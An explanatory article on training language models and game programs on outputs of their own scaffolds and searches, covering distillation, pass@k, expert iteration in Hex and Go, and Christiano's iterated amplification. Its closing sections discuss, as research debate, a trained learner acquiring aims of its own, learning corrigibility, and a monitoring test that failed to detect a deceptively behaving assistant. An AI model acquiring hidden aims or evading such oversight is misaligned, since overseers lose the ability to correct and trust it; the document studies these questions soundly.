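# Training AI models on the outputs of their own scaffolds and searches

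## The basic cycle, from a scaffold's outputs to new weights

A language model often does better work with the help of software that calls it many times, runs the code it writes, checks its answers or keeps notes for it during a long task. Developers can train the model on the better outputs that result, so that it later produces such outputs with less help or none. The trained model can then go back into the same software, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned from its own search in this way. In STaR, a 2022 method, a language model trains on those of its own explanations that reached correct answers. Whether training a model on its own improved outputs turns a one-time improvement into a continuing one is still in dispute.

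### What a scaffold adds

A language model is a neural network, which is made of simple, connected computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in its glossary as repeatedly adjusting these numbers using examples. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and a user's question changes only the text that the model reads.

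A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is code that calls a model repeatedly, keeps state and adds tools, checks or search. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness working in some environment, and counts workflows, memory, tools and runtime controls as parts of the harness. Either the model or the harness can change while the other stays the same.

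Changing the scaffold alone can improve a model's score a great deal. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. Every run beat the same model without a scaffold. The average gain was 0.275, and the best scaffold raised the score from about 0.49 to 0.91. Because the weights did not change, the score returns to its old level without the scaffold.

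If an operator keeps the scaffold permanently, its long prompts, tool descriptions and extra calls add to the cost of every task. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Harness-Zero* that the best harness differs between domains and between models, so the operator must either accept one compromise for everything or maintain a collection. Training can move part of the scaffold's gain into the weights, where it lasts.

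### One round

M₀ is the base model, meaning the model before a round of training. A[M₀], the scaffolded teacher, is the same model running inside scaffold A. It has the same weights as M₀ but does better because it uses more computation on each task, or uses it in a more orderly way.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a small, complete round of the cycle with Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model of about four billion parameters. A round begins with tasks, in this case 120 travel-planning problems in which the model must look up flights, hotels and distances and deliver a plan that a program can score. They set aside 72 problems for testing and used the other 48 to produce training data.

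The next step, amplification, gets better outputs from a fixed model. The team ran the model eight times on each of the 48 problems inside an improved harness, which included extra tools and a file of lessons from earlier failures. Each run produced a trajectory, the full record of the model's reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses.

Tian and colleagues then filtered out most of the 384 trajectories. Filtering requires a verifier, which is whatever judges an output. Here it was the scoring program, but it can also be a proof checker, a test suite, a trained model or the model itself. Producing many outputs and keeping only those that the verifier accepts is called rejection sampling. Tian and colleagues kept at most three trajectories per problem, and only those above a minimum score, which left 82 trajectories from 33 problems. The other 15 problems contributed nothing because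 no run on them scored high enough, so the student got no examples from the problems that the teacher did worst on.

Distillation trains a student, M₁, to produce directly what the teacher produced. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. For each step of a kept trajectory, let x be everything the model had read up to that point and y what it wrote next. Training adjusts the student's weights to maximize the sum of log M₁(y | x) over all kept steps, which makes the teacher's next words more probable. The environment's outputs appear in x, but the student does not learn to write them.

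The round ends with a re-test on the 72 unused problems, with the scaffold and without it. A second round would start from A[M₁].

In such experiments, the teacher sometimes includes help from a model other than the base model. Kimi K3 proposed the edits that produced Tian and colleagues' harness. In Ye and colleagues' training runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model than the student, corrected the student's actions as it worked. The student may learn some of the other model's competence, which would make its gain weaker evidence about what a model can achieve from its own outputs.

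### Three comparisons

In an example with invented numbers, a model solves 30% of a set of unseen tasks alone and 60% in a scaffold. After one round of training, the student solves 45% alone and 66% in the scaffold.

Comparing the student's score of 45 with the base model's 30 measures the improvement that training put into the weights. That improvement is 15 points, half of the 30 that the scaffold had added. This comparison is the most likely to look like success, even though the student can still be far worse than the scaffolded system that taught it.

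Whether a user can stop using the scaffold depends on how the student compares with the scaffolded teacher. With the student at 45 and the scaffolded teacher at 60, a user who cares only about results would do better to keep the scaffold. A user who also cares about cost might choose the student. On Ye and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks, the base model read 516,000 tokens (word fragments) per task in its specialised harness, while the student read 222,000 without that harness. A user could run the student twice on the same task and still use fewer tokens.

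Whether the cycle can usefully be repeated depends on how the re-scaffolded student, A[M₁], compares with the scaffolded teacher, A[M₀]. A[M₁] scores 66 and A[M₀] scores 60, with the same scaffold and different weights. A[M₁] will produce the training data for the next round. If it had scored only 60, M₁ would still be a better model than M₀ and would need less compute to run than A[M₀], but the second round's training data would be no better than the first's.

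A claim that the system "went from 30% to 66%" combines the gains from the scaffold and from training. The scaffold had already supplied 30 of those 36 points before any training. It also adds less to the student (21 points) than to the base model (30), presumably because the student has already learned some of what the scaffold provides.

Tian and colleagues measured all four quantities for Qwen3.5-4B and the nine-billion-parameter model in the same family. Their scores are average plan quality from 0 to 1, and "alone" here means inside a simpler starting harness.

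| | Invented example | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone, M₀ | 30% | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Scaffolded teacher, A[M₀] | 60% | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Student alone, M₁ | 45% | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Re-scaffolded student, A[M₁] | 66% | 0.379 | 0.449 |

The two students improve on their base models by almost the same amount, 0.126 and 0.131, and both match their teachers within measurement noise. They differ only when they are run with the scaffold again. The smaller student then beats its teacher by 0.082, more than the 0.05 that Tian and colleagues require before they trust that particular difference. The larger student beats its teacher by a negligible 0.007. Training gave the larger model the same improvement as the scaffold rather than an additional one, so on this evidence a second round would start no higher than the first.

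### Pass@k and sharpening

An average score of 30% does not show how the successes are spread. One model might solve three tasks in ten every time and the other seven never. Another might have a 30% chance on every task. A measure called pass@k separates them: it is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k independent attempts. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

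pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

for that task. The score for a whole test is the average of this over tasks. With eight attempts the first model still scores 30%, and the second scores 94%. Rare successes add up quickly: a task with p = 0.05 has a 34% chance of falling within eight attempts and a 96% chance within 64. A task with p = 0 never falls.

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that putting an estimate of p into the formula gives a biased result. If ten attempts all fail, the estimate of p is zero and the formula gives zero for any k. They instead draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. Both methods require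 the attempts to be independent draws, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. A scaffold violates this condition if it shows the model its first failure before the model tries again.

Pass@k also counts a problem as solved when any sample is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Codex-S, one of the code-writing models that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. But when they had no tests and chose the sample with the highest average probability under the model, it was correct for only 44.5%. Much of what a scaffold adds is the ability to pick out correct solutions that the model can already produce.

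At large k, pass@k also gives a rough estimate of which problems a model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used it to test whether training with automatically checked rewards lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret the result. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k does not, training has shifted probability towards solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

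Sharpening makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. The term comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), who studied models that train without outside feedback in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their simplest procedure, a model generates N responses to each prompt, keeps the one it assigns the highest probability, and trains on the responses it kept. The trained model then needs one sample per question to do what used to take N. Huang and colleagues note that this cannot create information that was not in the model. They treat the gain as computational, since the model already had the knowledge but needed a lot of computation to extract it. An outside verifier loosens the limit a little because its judgments are new information, but it can still only choose among outputs the teacher produces.

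### What would count as compounding

Saying that a loop levels off, degrades or compounds means little unless every round uses the same scaffold, the same number of attempts per task, the same amount of training, and test tasks that no round has trained on. A loop levels off if the gain per round shrinks towards zero, as when successive students score 45%, 51% and 53%. It degrades if a later student does worse than an earlier one, though the loss may show only in pass@k at large k while the single-attempt score is still rising. It compounds if the gains do not shrink because each round makes the next more productive, or if the student comes to solve tasks that the base model could not solve in many attempts.

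Two rounds use twice the sampling and training of one, so they might do better for that reason alone, even if M₁ is no better a source of data than M₀. A fair control would use the same total amount of sampling and training in one large round from M₀. Only an advantage over that control would show that M₁ was the better source.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, applied a similar pair of criteria to a four-billion-parameter model that learned to write small text-editing programs, with an exact checker as verifier. (He uses "amplification" for what is called sharpening above.) After two rounds of training on its own checked outputs, the student solved 53.0% of the easier test tasks within eight attempts, compared with 46.0% for the base model. With 64 attempts, the student solved 61.5% and the base model 68.0%. The student did better at the number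 of attempts people would use but could solve a narrower range of tasks, so reporting only one of these comparisons could have suggested either that training helped or that it hurt.

Because scores stop at 100%, a series of shrinking gains may reflect the test's ceiling as much as a weakening of the loop. Strozzi therefore divides each gain by the number of points still missing before that round. In the invented example, the student's rise from 30% to 45% closes 15 of 70 missing points, or 21%. If a second round raised the score to 57%, the gain would be smaller in points (12) but slightly larger as a share of the missing points (22%).

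Gains can also accumulate without any of them helping to produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction exact for AI progress as a whole. It considers how the speed of progress depends on the level already reached, with outside inputs such as human labour and computing power held constant. If a 1% higher level raises the speed by less than 1%, proportional growth slows and the process fizzles out. If it raises the speed by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if by more, growth accelerates by itself. By this standard, a loop that adds five points every round is fizzling, even though most people would consider that a good result. Compounding as defined above is a weaker condition than self-sustaining acceleration, so evidence of compounding is not evidence of such acceleration.

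*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines the stricter idea, recursive gain, as occurring when a system has helped build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less effort, or for which the same resources produce a bigger one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying thought to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who held that recursive self-improvement had to expand a system's capacity to improve and not merely its performance on tasks. Liu and colleagues likewise separate an agent from its improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. In the basic cycle, most of the improver stays the same, because people keep the scaffold, the verifier and the training recipe fixed and only the model inside them changes. A first round can therefore help a second only through better outputs from A[M₁].

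*SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, relies on that channel. Its agents build a library of reusable skills, and after each iteration the model trains on its own successful trajectories. According to the paper, this distillation step makes the improvement compound, because a better model solves harder tasks and its solutions yield richer skills for the next iteration. The argument is plausible, but it requires A[M₁] to beat A[M₀] by a useful margin every time, which Qwen3.5-4B did in its one round and Qwen3.5-9B did not. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

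## Learning from tree search: expert iteration in board games

In 2017 two groups independently published the same training loop for board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named it expert iteration and used it to train a program to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. DeepMind used the loop to train AlphaGo Zero to play Go, with about 100,000 times as much training computation. In both programs the scaffold is a search through possible continuations of the game.

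### The apprentice and the expert

Anthony and colleagues call the network alone the apprentice and the network combined with search the expert. These are the student and the scaffolded teacher of the basic cycle. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert searches from each position to evaluate the available moves. A new apprentice then trains to predict those evaluations, and combining it with search produces the next expert.

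The speed of the loop depends on how much better the expert search plays than the apprentice network, and on how closely the next apprentice imitates the search. The gap in playing strength limits how much the next apprentice can gain by imitation. Training therefore doesn't help if the search plays no better than the network or if the network cannot imitate the search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

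The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move a in a position s, it stores a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a) and a prior probability P(s,a), which is the network's first guess at how likely the move is to be the right one. In the version that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, the search repeats three steps, and each repetition is one simulation:

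1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a) until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The bonus is U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(s,a)), where Σ N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position and c is a constant. The bonus is large for moves that the network favours and shrinks as the search visits them.
2. Expansion and evaluation. The network reads the new position once. It returns a probability for each legal move, which the search stores as priors, and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.
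3. Backup. The search goes back up the path to the root, adds one to each visit count and updates each Q to the average of the values found below that move.

Older versions of tree search have no value network and evaluate a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game. Anthony and colleagues began with such a search, so their first expert could find good moves before any network had been trained.

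Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 16 simulations, the visit counts are 10, 5 and 1, and the average values are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. With c = 1, the first move scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.32, the second 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.50, and the third −0.2 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0. The next simulation goes to the second move, even though the first has a higher prior. After 100 simulations, the counts might be 24, 74 and 2.

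The training target is each move's share of the visits, N(s,a) / Σ N, here 0.24, 0.74 and 0.02. Training moves the network's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards these values. In similar positions later, the search starts by favouring the second move and can use its simulations to explore what follows it.

AlphaGo Zero's network learns the moves and the value together by minimizing

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

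The first term compares the predicted value v with the game's result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's visit shares π. The third, scaled by the constant c, penalizes large weights. In the example, the second term starts at 1.06 and reaches its minimum, 0.64, when p equals π. If the network had predicted v = 0.1 and the player had won, the first term would be 0.81.

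This loop discards much less data than rejection sampling does. Even a position from a lost game provides a useful training target for choosing moves, because the search compared the alternatives at that position regardless of how the game ended.

Visit shares also carry more information than the single move the search plays. Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network on each kind of target. The two were almost equally good at predicting the search's choice, with error rates of 47.7% for visit shares and 47.0% for single moves, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). When two moves are nearly equal, training on visit shares penalizes the network little for confusing them, so its mistakes do less harm to its play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the use of visit shares as targets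 in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program.

### Results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues began with a plain search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. They trained a network on 400,000 of the search's outputs, and the network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against it. After one round of imitation, the network alone was therefore about as strong as this first, weak search.

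They then re-scaffolded the student by putting the network inside the search. The guided search, A[M₁], beat the plain one, A[M₀], in 97% of games. Evaluating the network made each search about twice as slow, but using that time to run twice as many plain simulations would have won only 56% of games.

Later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final expert won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. The training curves had not levelled off when the run ended. However, the board was small (9×9), and the team could not obtain the stronger MoHex 2.0.

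### AlphaGo Zero and the gap that remained

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and random play. It chose each move in its training games with a search of 1,600 simulations. A new network began generating these games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the gain from each iteration as small. After three days, these gains had added up enough for AlphaGo Zero to beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

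A larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this wide, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

Without search, the trained network still reached a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier, complete search program that beat the European champion in 2015 and ran on 176 graphics processors. It remained far weaker than the same network with search, because every improvement in the network also improved the search.

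Chess programs show a similar but smaller gap. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to other games. Ratings in the table are comparable within a game but not between Go and chess.

| | Network alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
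| AlphaGo Zero, Go (Silver and colleagues) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The gap exists partly because the loop does not require the network to play well without search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero's network learned a policy just good enough for the search to turn into strong play. However, a gap remains even when a network is trained specifically to play without search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network on 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The network reached an Elo rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish.

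Networks that play without search are particularly weak at long forced sequences, presumably because one pass through a network allows only a fixed amount of computation. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested a network that learned from Leela's searches. It solved 99.9% of problems with a forced checkmate in one move, but only 58.0% of those with a mate in five. They also note that the network had trained on positions from games played with search, while a network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. Further self-play without search, which should correct that mismatch, added at most about 17 Elo points.

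In some tasks, a network trained with search can play nearly as well without it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero, on eight tasks that included video games, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. On a scale where the full system scored 100% and a random policy 0%, agents that trained with search but played without it scored a median of 90.3%. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time. Search helped training in two ways, by supplying better targets and by leading the agent into more useful situations. Agents with only one of these benefits scored about 67 to 69%, compared with 47% for agents that looked only one step ahead.

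In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured what networks learn from a search separately from what the search adds during play. They trained networks with and without a rule-based search module that flagged forced defensive moves, then tested both kinds with the module off. An ordinary search of 32 simulations stayed on throughout. In Gomoku (five in a row), the networks trained with the module found the required defence 26.3% of the time, against 13.8% for the others. In Go the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%. With the module back on, both kinds scored close to 100%, as its design guarantees, so most of the complete system's gain still came from the module.

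### Exchanging training for search

More training can replace search at a fixed level of skill, even though a network plays worse alone than with search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training replaces a given amount of search in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played 2,800 saved snapshots of them against each other. On the 9×9 board he also varied the size of the search at test time from 1 to 512 positions.

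Each tenfold increase in training computation could let an agent play equally well with about 15 times less computation at test time. If the network stays the same size, an agent that needs to search 225 positions could manage with 15 after ten times as much training, and with one, which amounts to no search, after a hundred times as much. Training beyond that point can't reduce test-time computation further because there is no search left to remove.

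Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less computation at test time than in training. His explanation for the result is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

The exchange rate describes the combinations of training and search that use the least compute across many networks of different sizes, so it does not measure how much search a single network can absorb. It is also compatible with AlphaGo Zero's ratings, because a better-trained network can match an older system that uses search and still improve when search is added, until its play is perfect.

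In Jones's experiments, each training run improved from random play and then levelled off at a strength that depended on the network. Across the best runs, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play approached perfection, so successive rounds using equal computation would bring smaller and smaller gains. The loop does not compound by that measure, but it does in the sense of carrying a model beyond what the base model could reach with many attempts, since no practical number of random games would contain play like AlphaGo Zero's.

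### Why the loop kept going

Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things AlphaGo Zero had to be given for Go. With it, the search could work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), relaxes this condition by searching inside a learned model of the game. However, when Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents use up to 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated.

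Even MuZero learned from the real results of its games, and reliable results matter more to the training loop than exact rules do. If the network overrates a kind of position, the search steers towards it and the next network learns to do the same. Lost games correct the mistake, because the rules decide the winner, whatever the network predicted. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy only as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

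Self-play also kept the difficulty at the right level. If a player wins or loses every game, the results don't show which moves were better. Self-play avoids this by providing an opponent of equal strength that improves whenever the player does. Self-play also removed the limit set by human examples. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games, and although it was better at predicting professional moves, the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

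The last condition is a search that improves almost any reasonable policy it starts from. Tree search does this because it can depart from the network's preferences one move at a time. Suppose a winning line needs ten moves, each of which the network would choose with probability 0.1. Sampling whole games would find the line about once in ten billion attempts. A tree search can find it much sooner if the value estimates rise along the line, because the search spends more visits on the moves that follow a promising one.

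Not every search has this property. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search in trained agents with a breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless of the network's priors, and performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator. The value network was unreliable in positions the agents would normally never reach. A search can also fail by being too small, because it then mostly repeats the move the network already ranked highest. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that such searches can produce many positions with little new information about which moves are better. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the root so that the search could try any legal move.

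Meeting all four conditions still does not guarantee steady progress. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of increasing size on four games. Larger networks played better in Connect Four and Pentago, but in Oware and Checkers, networks beyond a certain size played worse. Many different games of Oware or Checkers end in the same few positions, so those positions appear very often in the training data. The largest networks became more accurate on them but less accurate on the early positions that mattered more.

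### What a language model lacks

A language model has exact rules only for how adding a word changes a text. An agent that sends an email or edits a database cannot calculate what will happen next, so it has to act and observe the result, and it often cannot go back and try another branch.

Most of a language model's tasks also lack an unambiguous signal of success. Expert iteration carries over so directly to theorem proving because a proof checker provides one, and a good test suite comes close for code. But no rule determines whether an essay is sound or a business plan is wise. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a scheme for such tasks, modelled partly on AlphaGo Zero.

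Unlike an opponent that improves, a fixed set of problems does not get harder as the model gets better. Once the model solves a problem on every attempt, further attempts provide no new information. Someone then has to supply harder problems, or build a system that generates them and can still check the answers.

Tree search is harder to apply to language models than to Go. AlphaGo Zero's network chose among at most 362 moves, and its estimate of who was winning could guide the search long before the game ended. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, and the value of a half-finished argument is hard to estimate. Many scaffolds therefore sample complete answers and select among them, so a solution that requires ten unlikely steps has to appear whole in a single sample before the model can learn from it.

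## Amplification without an outside reward: Christiano's scheme

Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, replaces the tree search with a person who delegates. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and in the next round the person delegates to copies of that model.

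In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) intend the scheme for tasks that nobody can score, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge such designs badly, and the real results take about ten years to appear. But a person can ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and then divide those questions further. Combining the answers involves value judgments, such as which risks to accept, and the model is meant to learn these along with the facts.

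### Two rounds by hand

Let H be the person and Mₙ the model after n rounds. The scaffolded teacher is Amplify(H, Mₙ), which means H working with several copies of Mₙ, and each round produces

Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ))

M₀ can answer at random, in which case the first teacher is in effect H alone.

One of the 2018 tasks is to find where a number ends up after a permutation σ, which rearranges a set of numbers, has acted on it k times. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 5. H can look up a single step and knows that a longer run can be split into two equal halves, plus a single step if the total is odd.

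In the first round, H needs to know where 1 ends up after two steps. H looks up that 1 goes to 4 and 4 goes to 2, and answers 2. M₁ trains on many such questions and answers, covering many permutations, until it can read a new permutation and give the result of two or three steps at once.

In the second round, the question is where 1 ends up after four steps. H asks one copy of M₁ where 1 goes in two steps and gets 2, then asks another where 2 goes in two steps and gets 5. M₂ trains on the question and the final answer, 5, but not on the sub-questions or their answers. By the fifth round, the student answers questions about 32 to 63 steps. H still asks at most three sub-questions per question, but the student must learn to do in one go what would otherwise take up to 63 look-ups.

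### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and his co-authors trained a small neural network on this task and four others: evaluating a variable defined through a chain of assignments, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a graph, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point. They raised the problem size from 8 to 64, increasing it whenever the network correctly predicted at least 85% of its teacher's answers.

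A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, played the role of H, and sub-questions about single facts, such as where σ sends 1, automatically received correct answers. To call the algorithm less often, the team trained a second network to imitate how it chose sub-questions and combined answers. This imitator then produced the main network's training data. These processes ran in parallel, so the teacher improved continuously instead of in separate rounds.

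Some decompositions included checks. For example, to find the first step of a shortest route, H got two candidates, checked whether each was linked to the starting point and, if both were, kept the one the model judged closer. This way H could improve on an answer the model had already given, much as a tree search improves on a network's first choice.

Compared with supervised learning on the true answers, amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed far less help from the expert algorithm, because learning how to split a question was much easier than learning to answer it. Supervised learning took tens of millions of true answers, while amplification consulted the algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task.

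Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed the method among those that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this family of oversight methods in production.

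### A training signal built from parts

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, such as the result of a game, whereas iterated amplification builds one from scratch. What counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H splits questions and combines the results. (A recent loop called multi-agent self-supervision also does without an outside reward, by having the model judge itself.)

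Christiano saw this as an advantage for safety. In his post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he wrote that nobody knows how to write a reward that tracks what people care about. He took from AlphaGo Zero the idea of instead repeatedly improving a model with a procedure that preserves its aims, then training the model to imitate the result. He thought tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would not preserve those aims, but letting a well-meaning model think for longer might.

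The disadvantage is that mistakes are harder to correct. A commenter on the post pointed out that every simulated game of Go has a winner, even when both players are bad, while a model consulting copies of itself gets no such signal. Someone conceded in reply that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. In the 2018 experiments, the correct answers to single-fact questions provided some of that grounding, but in the transit example, many of the smallest questions would be matters of judgment.

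### Whether hard questions decompose

Christiano and colleagues argue that delegation can work even when it is very inefficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the next model can still learn something from them. However, Nguyen notes in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) that a round helps only if distillation loses less ability than amplification adds.

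Even if every round helps, the loop approaches a limit. Christiano calls an idealised version of this limit HCH, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. At some point, adding more copies no longer changes the answer. Improvement is therefore unlimited only if a person with enough patient helpers could eventually solve any problem.

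Some problems may require one mind to hold all the details at once, and Nguyen suggests that finding a mathematical proof could be one of them. Yudkowsky made the same point with a thought experiment about workers who know only arithmetic and each live for one day. He could not see how they would invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks unless they were carrying out an algorithm that none of them understood. Christiano replied that the disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and that they should look for simple tasks to test this.

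*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes one such test, in which delegating sub-tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-tasks covered what a conversation was about but no longer addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Checking the sub-answers would not have revealed this failure, since all of them could have been correct.

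### How errors grow

Suppose an answer depends on ten sub-answers, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The combined answer is right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the student copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, it is now wrong 9.6% of the time. In the next round, ten of its answers are combined to answer a harder question, and that combined answer is wrong 63% of the time.

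Christiano's remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, is to have several copies do the same sub-task and check one another. In the simplest version, three copies answer and H takes the majority. If the copies err independently, each with probability ε, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. The table applies this formula to the same example.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
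|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per sub-question | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Majority of three | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| Majority of three, weaker model | 5% | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |

Voting removes errors faster than delegation adds them only when the error rate is below about 3.5%. Any mistakes that distillation adds would lower that threshold.

Real copies are unlikely to err independently, because they have the same weights. An input that misleads one may mislead all three, and then the vote won't correct the error. Christiano hoped to handle such inputs by showing each copy only small, simple pieces of information. In 2018 he offered money for good objections to his approach. According to *Prize for probable problems*, $3,000 went to an argument that this protection would be harder to achieve than it seemed, and $5,000 went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn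 corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

Voting also requires the copies to recognise a good answer. If there are 99 different good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot tell which is bad, voting will not bring the error rate below 1%.

The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of this error growth. On the permutation task, the student was always less accurate than its teacher, and the teacher was slightly less accurate at each level than the student had been at the level below, because it needed several correct sub-answers. These drops in accuracy were small enough for the network to learn the task, but there were only five levels and the basic facts were always correct.

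### Whether distillation preserves aims

In comments on Nguyen's overview, Christiano writes that the scheme is meant to prevent intentional catastrophic actions, but that a well-meaning AI could still make a catastrophic mistake. The argument for safety therefore depends on each student inheriting its teacher's aims as well as its answers.

Several participants in the Alignment Forum discussions considered distillation the weakest part of the plan. One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* said the hardest challenge was making distillation safe. A student can match its teacher on every training question and still behave differently elsewhere. Yudkowsky argued that a learner able to imitate a person closely would have to be extremely capable itself, and that training might give it aims of its own. He also doubted that amplification was safe, since a large group of well-meaning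 workers can carry out a plan that none of them understands.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan did not rely on it. Students could make plenty of mistakes as long as they were not pursuing harmful ends. His main reply was that capability would rise gradually. People would never have to control a very powerful system from scratch, because a slightly weaker system they already trusted would help them train it. The teacher, made of many copies of that weaker system, would be more capable than its student and could examine the student's reasoning as well as its answers.

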